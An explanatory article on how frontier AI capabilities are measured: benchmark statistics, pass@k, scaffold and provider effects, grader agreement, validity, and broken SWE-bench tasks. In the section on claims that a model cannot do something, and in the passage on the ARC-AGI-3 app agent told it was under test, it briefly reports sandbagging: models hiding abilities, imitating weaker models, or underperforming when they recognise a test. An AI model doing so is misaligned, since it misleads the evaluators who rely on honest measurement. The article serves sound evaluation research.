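# How the capabilities of frontier AI models are established: benchmarks, red-teaming, demonstrations and case reports

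## What it takes to show that a model can do something

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce answers piece by piece and can also operate other software when connected to it. Developers do not program a model's abilities one by one, so evaluators have to try the model out to learn what it can do. They set exams, ask experts to probe for the worst output it will produce, follow it through a single job for days, compare people who work with and without it, and study incidents afterward. Claims that "the model can do X" draw on all of this work, and they vary a good deal in strength.

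A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. Reliability is how regularly it does it, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. A model may be able to write a program that exploits a security flaw, succeed in only one attempt out of five, and still refuse almost everyone who asks. Some philosophers include reliability in the definition of capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes such a definition from Harding and Sharadin, among others, on which a system has a capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It helps to measure the two separately, because a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts is already useful to anyone who can make fifty attempts.

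### From shared test sets to "Sparks"

For most of the history of machine learning, researchers showed what a program could do by its score on a shared test set. They collect examples with known answers, train the program on one part and test it on the rest, which it has not seen. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early tests drew both parts from the same source, so the test closely matched the training conditions. Later, universities and companies could compare their programs by a single score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Anyone with the data could rerun the test, and better methods got better scores. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites the statistician David Donoho, who calls such benchmarks the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of empirical success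 in the field.

This worked well while the test closely matched the claim. A program that sorted photographs, for example, was tested on sorting photographs. But language models can be given almost any request, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe a growing gap between what evaluators test and what people then claim.

In March 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) the team meant systems with broad abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level, according to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023). The paper relied mainly on chosen examples. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a May 2023 New York Times article, describes several. The researchers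 asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and the model proposed placing three rows of eggs on the book with the laptop on top. They also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a program that draws a unicorn. They then deleted the code that drew the horn and asked the model to make the drawing a unicorn again, which it did. The unicorn example came closest to an experiment, because memorising a drawing is unlikely to be enough to repair an altered version of it.

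The team did not claim that GPT-4 came close to doing everything a human can do, and The Decoder quotes an explicit disclaimer. Critics objected to the form of the evidence. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out, in the article that Khaleej Times reprinted, that the paper's own introduction describes the approach as subjective and informal. Outsiders also could not repeat the tests, because Microsoft had used a version from before the safety training and described the public version as less powerful. The psychologist Gary Marcus added, in a post that Communications of the ACM republished, that nobody could seriously test the central claim without the training data, which no outsider could access.

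*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) treats "Sparks" as the moment when the claim of general intelligence for language models became explicit. It contrasts that claim with François Chollet's 2019 argument that enough training data can produce skill at a test without any general capacity to reason. Chollet's argument counts against benchmark scores at least as much as against hand-picked examples, and both have been in dispute since. The examples in "Sparks" establish that an early GPT-4 gave these answers at least once, but not how often it would have done so. Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, conceded at the time that the behaviour was not always consistent.

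### Four claims and the evidence each needs

A claim about a model's abilities may mean that the model has done a task at least once, that it succeeds at the task at some rate, that it does the task better than another model, or that it cannot do the task.

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task at least once. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe this as a lower bound. A system that completes a task can do at least that much, and later failures do not change this. To establish that a success is genuine, someone has to check that the result is correct, that the model had not met the answer in its training data or found it online during the test, that it did the task instead of exploiting the scoring rule, and that no human supplied the decisive step. Even then, it is unclear how far the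 success carries over to other settings.

Calculating a success rate requires a defined pool of tasks and a count of every attempt, including failures. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. Barnett and Thiergart accept that figure as a prediction of how the model will do on further questions from the same set. Real attacks are not drawn from a test set, so the model's success rate in them may be higher or lower.

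To show that one model is better than another, evaluators have to give both the same tasks under comparable conditions, and enough tasks that luck does not decide the ranking. They also have to choose whether to give both models identical tools or give each the tools that work best for it. Either choice can seem fair, and the ranking can depend on it. Scores usually show which model is better, but not by how much. A model that scores 60% on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one that scores 40%, but the scores don't show that it is 50% better, because nobody knows how much mathematical ability a percentage point represents.

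The claim that a model cannot do something covers every prompt, tool, budget and further attempt, but evaluators try only some of these. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A model that fails a test may still have the ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes it as widely accepted that tests give only a lower bound on capability, because better prompts, tools or further training might have brought the ability out. A model may also hide what it can do. The same paper cites experiments by van der Weij and colleagues, who found that further training can make a model imitate the abilities of a weaker one.

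Some claims that a model cannot do something need no testing. For example, a model without a network connection cannot send an email. But when the evidence is a run of failures, it supports only the claim that the model's success rate on the tested tasks is probably below some figure, given the tools, prompts and budget used.

### The arithmetic of few attempts

If a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system that succeeds 2% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Someone who makes 100 attempts and publishes the best one will usually have a success to publish, and readers who see only that attempt can't tell it from a success by a system that never fails.

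A system that has failed 30 times out of 30 may still have a success rate of up to roughly 10%. A true rate of 9.5% would produce 30 straight failures one time in twenty, and by convention statisticians rule out only rates that would make the observed result rarer than that. The upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 straight failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even a rate of 0.1% can matter, because someone who can run 5,000 automated attempts at that rate has a 99% chance of at least one success.

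All this assumes that the failures are independent. If the same broken tool stopped the model in thirty runs, those runs are closer to one failure than to thirty.

Evaluators usually express the uncertainty in a measured rate as a confidence interval. The procedure for calculating a 95% confidence interval would produce a range containing the true rate 95% of the time if the whole experiment were repeated many times. For 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and for 600 in 1,000, from about 57% to 63%. For one success in a single attempt, it runs from 2.5% to 100%, so a single success is good evidence that a model can do a task but almost no evidence of how often it will succeed. Comparing models takes more data. If one model solves 70 of 100 tasks and another solves 60, the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points when the results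 are treated as independent, so the two models may be equally good. Running both models on the same tasks often narrows the range. The interval accounts only for chance, so it can be very narrow even when many of the test's answers have leaked.

For the probability of at least one success in k attempts, researchers use the name pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written problems. They drew n = 200 answers per problem, ran each against a set of automatic checks, and counted the number c that passed. Their estimate for one problem is

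pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked at random from the 200, are all wrong. If just one of the 200 is right, a random hundred includes it half the time, so pass@100 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 0.5% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 39%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

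Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The problems varied widely in how hard they were for Codex. On three that the paper prints, the chance that a single answer passed was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, it takes about 600 answers to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

Pass@k is useful only if someone or something can recognise the right answer among the k attempts. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems at the first attempt and 77.5% when automatic checks selected a correct answer from a hundred attempts. When Chen and colleagues instead selected the answer to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without using the checks, it solved 44.5%. The higher figure is relevant when answers are easy to check, as with code that has good tests, but not when a patient asks for a diagnosis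 and has no such check.

Reliability depends on the chance that every attempt succeeds. A system that succeeds nine times out of ten gets through ten attempts without a failure only 35% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues cite Stephan Rabanser and others, who found that agents (models that use tools to act over many steps) have improved quickly in average accuracy but much more slowly in reliability.

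### What is on test, and what the result means

"The model" is shorthand in all of these claims. Evaluators test a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions (some organisations call it a harness), and a budget of time, computation and money. Sometimes a human also helps. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computation and training to bring out the model's best performance, and the best way to do it depends on what is being measured. In one of the Codex experiments, the best setting for randomness in the model's output was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred attempts, because varied answers help when only one has to be right.

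An agent that could do a job may fail because of an incidental obstacle, such as a service's limit on requests or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. Kapoor and colleagues propose letting a human clear such obstacles and recording when, why and how it happened, as they did when an agent published a simple iPhone app with one avoidable intervention. This gives a better view of the best the agent can do, but leaves some doubt about which parts of the work were the agent's. They call the best case an "upper bound", while Barnett and Thiergart call a demonstrated success a "lower bound". The terms are compatible because the best run on record is the most the system has done so far, and it may be capable of more.

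The researchers deliberately told the app agent that it was being evaluated. They reasoned that success shows the capability whether or not the agent has been told about the test. This seems right, but a failure doesn't establish that the capability is missing, because a model that recognises a test might perform below its ability.

A test result can be good evidence for a narrow claim about a model's ability without supporting a broader one. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra questions, from a construct, which they can only infer, such as mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is reasonable to expect that it can also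 solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the techniques overlap. The claim that it reasons like a human expert needs far more evidence, since the Olympiad problems do little to test common sense or adaptability.

Other people can check a result in two ways. Reproducibility means that they can run the evaluation again and compare outcomes. Replicability, as Kapoor and colleagues use the word, means that they can recheck the analysis from released logs, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. Researchers in other fields define these terms differently, sometimes with the meanings swapped. Logs can be checked even after a company has withdrawn the model. But the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and readers may miss something. The logs of a published run also don't show how many unpublished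 runs came before it.

### From single questions to open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues arrange the methods of evaluation along a gradient with five levels.

| Method | What the model does | How evaluators judge it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | Answers one question at a time | Comparison with a known answer | MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) |
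| Open-ended chat | Replies freely to varied requests | Rating of the reply, often by another model | WildBench, Arena-Hard |
| Agent benchmarks, outcome only | Works through many steps with tools | Automatic check of the end result | SWE-bench (repairs to real software), WebArena (errands on websites) |
| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | Works through many steps with tools | Check of the result and study of the logs | The time-horizon tests of METR, a research nonprofit |
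| Open-world evaluations | Works on one long, realistic task or a few | Mainly close reading of the logs | A C compiler written by agents, a small office shop run by one |

Five features help determine whether an evaluation counts as open-world: whether it involves live users and services, how long and complex the task is, how many tasks there are, whether humans may intervene, and whether people judge the result by reading logs or by a single aggregate score. No single feature is decisive. The C compiler project ran in a closed environment but still counts as open-world, because it was a single long task and people judged its outcome by studying it closely.

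Large sets of short questions suit claims about rates and rankings because they provide many attempts under equal conditions. An open-world run can cost thousands of dollars, so evaluators make only one or a few. Results can then differ more between two runs of the same agent than between two agents, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that such studies cannot cleanly rank models. The studies can, however, record a first success at something no benchmark contains, possibly well before the ability becomes common. How open-world an evaluation is depends on the scoring as much as the task. OpenAI designed GDPval, a collection of long professional assignments, for expert human graders, which places it near the open-world end. Most published results come from a version graded by a language model, which works much more like an ordinary agent benchmark.

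## How a benchmark score is produced and how well it can be repeated

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the choices of whoever runs the test. The evaluator picks the questions, writes the instructions, connects the model to its tools, decides how many attempts it gets and judges the answers. Two evaluators can make all of these choices differently and still publish their results under the same benchmark's name.

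### From a set of questions to a percentage

Most evaluators start from a published set of items but do not always use all of it. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, gives this as an example of how difficult test environments are to maintain. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could have scored anything from about 67% to 71% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23.

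The evaluator then writes a prompt around each item. GPQA Diamond leaves little room for variation because it consists of 198 science questions with four possible answers each, but the four programs for running it that Epoch AI compared all word the instructions differently. Their default temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, ranges from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Most or all of this six-point range may be chance, because Epoch AI did not find the differences statistically significant and saw a similar spread when it used the same implementation again. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless attributes the range to the configuration.

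Prompts can matter more when the model has to produce a finished piece of work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on OpenAI's collection of professional assignments and noticed that GPT-5 often lost to human professionals because of sloppy formatting. They then added general instructions, not tailored to any assignment, telling the model to convert each file to images and inspect them before submitting. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

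For tests in which the model uses tools, the evaluator also chooses a scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up a benchmark. Using the same scaffold for every model makes the models easier to compare, while using a leading commercial product such as Claude Code gives a better idea of the most a model can do. An evaluator who tunes the scaffold separately for each model may also end up tuning it for the test.

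Governments have started to give advice on this choice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends that evaluators always judge every model's answers by the same criteria and with the same graders. How strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on their purpose, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what that model could do. The guidance also recommends recording each change made to the prompt between runs and its effect on the results.

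Evaluators usually run a model on someone else's computers, sending it requests through an API, an interface for programs. Several companies may offer the same open model, so Epoch AI varied the company and held everything else constant. According to The Decoder's description of the resulting chart, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Some providers refused requests that came too quickly, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the advertised limit. In one case, Amazon's service never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so all three levels produced the same performance.

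These gaps come mostly from differences in the quality of the service. For this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, which it does not normally do for published scores. Still, an evaluator who overlooked such errors would publish a score far below what the model can achieve. Epoch AI found that providers served new models noticeably worse than established ones, so the risk is greatest just after a release, when interest in the score is highest. Using a developer's own interface can also make a large difference. MiniMax reports a gain of 23 points on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, from using its own interface instead of the standard one.

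Evaluators also choose how many attempts the model gets and how to combine the results. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* documents how much these choices vary between developers and between one developer's releases. OpenAI averaged four trials for o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, and Google averaged ten for Gemini 3. Averaging more trials reduces random variation in the score without changing its expected value. Majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and the most common answer counts, can change the expected score. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI used 64 votes for o1 and 8 for o3.

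### Who or what grades the answers

For a multiple-choice test, a program searches the model's reply for a letter and compares it with the key. This costs almost nothing and gives the same verdict every time, although it can mark a correct answer wrong if the reply has an unexpected format. For a coding task, the evaluator runs automatic tests on the code. The verdict is only as reliable as the tests, and some benchmarks contain faulty ones. Neither method works for a legal memo or a slide presentation, where several answers may be good. The International Network warns that automating grading can push evaluators toward testing abilities that a machine can easily score.

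The full GDPval collection has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of them. For each of these 220, professionals in the relevant occupation read the assignment and ranked the model's work against a human expert's, with neither labelled. Every model did each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. The graders rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, as good as or better than the human expert's.

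Expert grading has weaknesses too. Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders could sometimes guess which model had done the work, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts also often disagreed. The researchers scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two grades as one minus the difference between them. By this measure, agreement between two human experts averaged 70.8%.

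The researchers then trained a version of GPT-5 to grade the work, and it agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time. They describe this as only five points below the human figure, which is correct but makes the grader look better than it is. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on the same scale, so the automatic grader improves on that floor by about three quarters as much as a second human does. It agreed less with the experts when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automatic grading, for example because the grader could not go online or run languages other than Python, and they still recommend using human experts.

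Many published GDPval results come from the version graded by a language model, which Kapoor and colleagues identify as GDPval-AA. The 65.7% agreement figure applies to OpenAI's grader and can't be assumed to hold for another. GDPval-AA scores and win rates from OpenAI's experts therefore measure different things, even though the assignments are the same. The International Network recommends checking any automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and evaluators would have to repeat this whenever they change the grader or test a new kind of model.

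### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra.

In July, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the attempts and reports that ARC Prize's harness, or scaffold, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction,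 which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, on games outside the public set. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

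| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from runs with different harnesses and different effort levels. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is about 36 points. Effort made little difference once the model could keep its reasoning. With effort set to "none" in the harness that allowed this, Astra still scored 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

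ARC Prize compares models with the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter result measures how well a model plays with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both results with labels.

OpenAI announced the higher figure on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which says that the model "saturates" the benchmark and lists its 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed to match real-world use more closely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% spread widely without this caveat, including in TNW's own launch coverage. The comparison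 suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain in the Standard harness was 55, so over a third of the advertised gain came from the change of harness. Astra is still clearly much better than Sol at these games.

OpenAI's argument for its settings is reasonable. ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex already use them, and customers want to know how the product performs, not how it would perform with part of its memory removed. But this argument supports giving every model equivalent features, and the launch table mixed results with and without them. The claim of saturation also holds only for the Provider Adapter harness, since the 62.7% scored without it leaves plenty of room to separate models.

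Neither score settles the broader claim about general intelligence. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### How much of a score is chance

Even when evaluators keep the whole set-up fixed, a second run or a different draw of questions would give a somewhat different score. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the usual estimate of this uncertainty is the standard error,

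√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of a score of 80% on 500 items is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. For a score of 50% on 43 items, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 43), or 7.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 76% to 84% for the larger test and from 35% to 65% for the smaller one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 43 problems, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score is certain.

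It isn't always clear which true rate a score is meant to estimate. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for luck in the choice of questions even though the questions are fixed. NIST found that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

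Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from a model's inconsistent answers to the same question, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If a model has an 80% chance of success on every one of 500 questions, ten runs reduce the standard error of its score from 1.8 points to 0.6. If it instead always solves the same 400 questions and always fails the other 100, further runs add nothing, and the standard error for similar questions outside the test remains 1.8 points. Real models fall somewhere in between. In a NIST comparison, models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on checking whether logical arguments were valid. Compared with the logic tasks, their results on the table problems were more consistent across runs of the same problem but varied more from one problem to the next.

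To separate these sources of variation, NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. When NIST applied them to results from 22 language models, the mixed models often gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averaging did, but they require more assumptions about the data.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but related questions often are not. Suppose a test asks five questions about each of 100 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get all five questions wrong. In the extreme case, where it gets all five right or all five wrong for every passage, the 500 questions carry only as much information as 100, and the standard error at a score of 80% is 4.0 points instead of 1.8. Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each passage as the unit.

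When two models answer the same questions, pairing their results makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 77% on the same 500 questions. If an evaluator treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, and a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. But suppose both models solved 370 of the questions and both failed 85. The higher-scoring model alone solved 30 and the other alone solved 15, so only these 45 questions distinguish the models. With pairing, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the gap is probably real. To pair the results, the evaluator needs each model's result on every question, which a table of percentages does not contain.

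Reporting only the best of several results also biases a score upward. OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives the highest score achieved at any reasoning-effort setting. If the model were equally capable at six settings, and each score had an independent standard error of 1.8 points, the highest of the six would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

Official guidance increasingly recommends reporting these uncertainties next to the score. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft practices for running benchmarks and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. The International Network's guidance suggests a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given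 size.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of scaffold, provider or grader. With 50,000 items, the standard error for a score of 80% would be 0.2 points, but another evaluator using a different scaffold might still get a score 11 points away. Publishing the exact set-up helps more with this problem than adding items. Epoch AI, for example, publishes its task definitions and runs every model with an empty system message (the standing instructions that come before a request) and the default temperature of the model's API.

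### Whether an agent succeeds again

Two models can both average 80% on a benchmark, one by solving the same 80% of tasks every time and the other by having an 80% chance on each task. The first is easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks to give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures to capture what the average leaves out, covering consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and how much harm its failures do.

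Researchers can measure an agent's consistency by running each task several times, calculating the share of successes p, and averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if the agent solves it every time or never, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. To measure robustness, they reword the instructions, change the data format, or make tools fail at random, then divide the new accuracy by the original. To measure how well the agent predicts its own success, they ask it after each task how confident it is and compare the answer with the outcome.

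Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, which involve web research and work with files, and 26 of τ-bench's original airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

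Progress was uneven across the measures. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but merely rewording the instructions still made many of them do worse. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some of the latest were worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The most recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often. Rabanser and colleagues keep this safety measure out of the overall score so that a good average cannot hide rare but severe failures.

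The consistency measure can fall when an agent improves, which makes the slow progress harder to interpret. If an agent goes from always failing a task to solving it in three runs out of five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Some of the apparent stagnation could therefore come from agents that are partway to mastering harder tasks. The chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts avoids this problem, and the researchers found a gap between that figure and pass@k, the chance of at least one success. They acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and that another scaffold could produce a different pattern.

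An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to a programmer who reviews every change, but a company could not safely let it issue refunds on its own.

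## Whether benchmark scores measure the ability they name

A benchmark score can be easy to repeat and still measure something other than the ability in the benchmark's name. For example, GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems on which a program compares the model's final answer with a key. A model that gets 95% of them right can clearly solve most problems of this kind. Repeating the test cannot establish its construct validity, which here means whether a high score shows that a model is good at mathematical reasoning, the ability GSM8K was designed to measure.

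### Kinds of validity

Psychologists have studied whether a test measures what it is meant to measure since the 1950s, because nobody can observe reasoning or a personality trait directly. They distinguish several kinds of validity, and a test can have one without another.

Content validity is how well a test's questions cover the ability it names. GSM8K's problems need only basic arithmetic, so a high score is little evidence of skill in geometry or proofs. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts some other result that matters, such as how accurately a model checks a company's accounts. Establishing it requires measuring both for a range of models and seeing whether they correlate. Convergent validity means that models with high GSM8K scores also do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning. Discriminant validity means that the score doesn't depend on unrelated abilities.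 GSM8K's developers acknowledged that some of the difficulty lies in reading comprehension, and they gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes would not be mistaken for failures of reasoning.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more cautious about claims that extend to logical reasoning. They also note that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original ones had leaked into training data. To explain why such verdicts apply to particular claims, Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

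### How benchmark developers justify their tests

To find out how often developers provide such evidence, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reduced these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected and reviewed 445 articles that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

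Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested. Alignment benchmarks, for example, often test for "harmlessness", which people define differently. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions only from data that was already available. Such data can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. The mathematics competition AIME, for example, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score does not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence for the benchmark's construct validity.

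A benchmark can be valid even if its developers never justified it, so these figures show how well developers support their tests, not how many of the tests are invalid. The review had two people assess only 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Figures that depend on judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, are therefore less certain than those a reader can look up, such as the share of articles that report a statistical test. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of model launches.

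### Graders that reject good work and accept bad work

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and consists of a reported problem that a human programmer has already fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes the same hidden tests that the human's fix passed. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500.

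Many flawed tasks remained in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. To pass one of these tasks, a model had to include a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't mention. For example, one task was based on a change in which a programmer had fixed three problems, and the tests checked all three although the description covered only one.

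About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the slowdown may have come more from the benchmark than from the models.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a review by human engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249.

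Some of these flaws raise scores. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best models had scored 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones are worth only 70 points, so a model that scores 80 must have earned at least 10 points on broken tasks.

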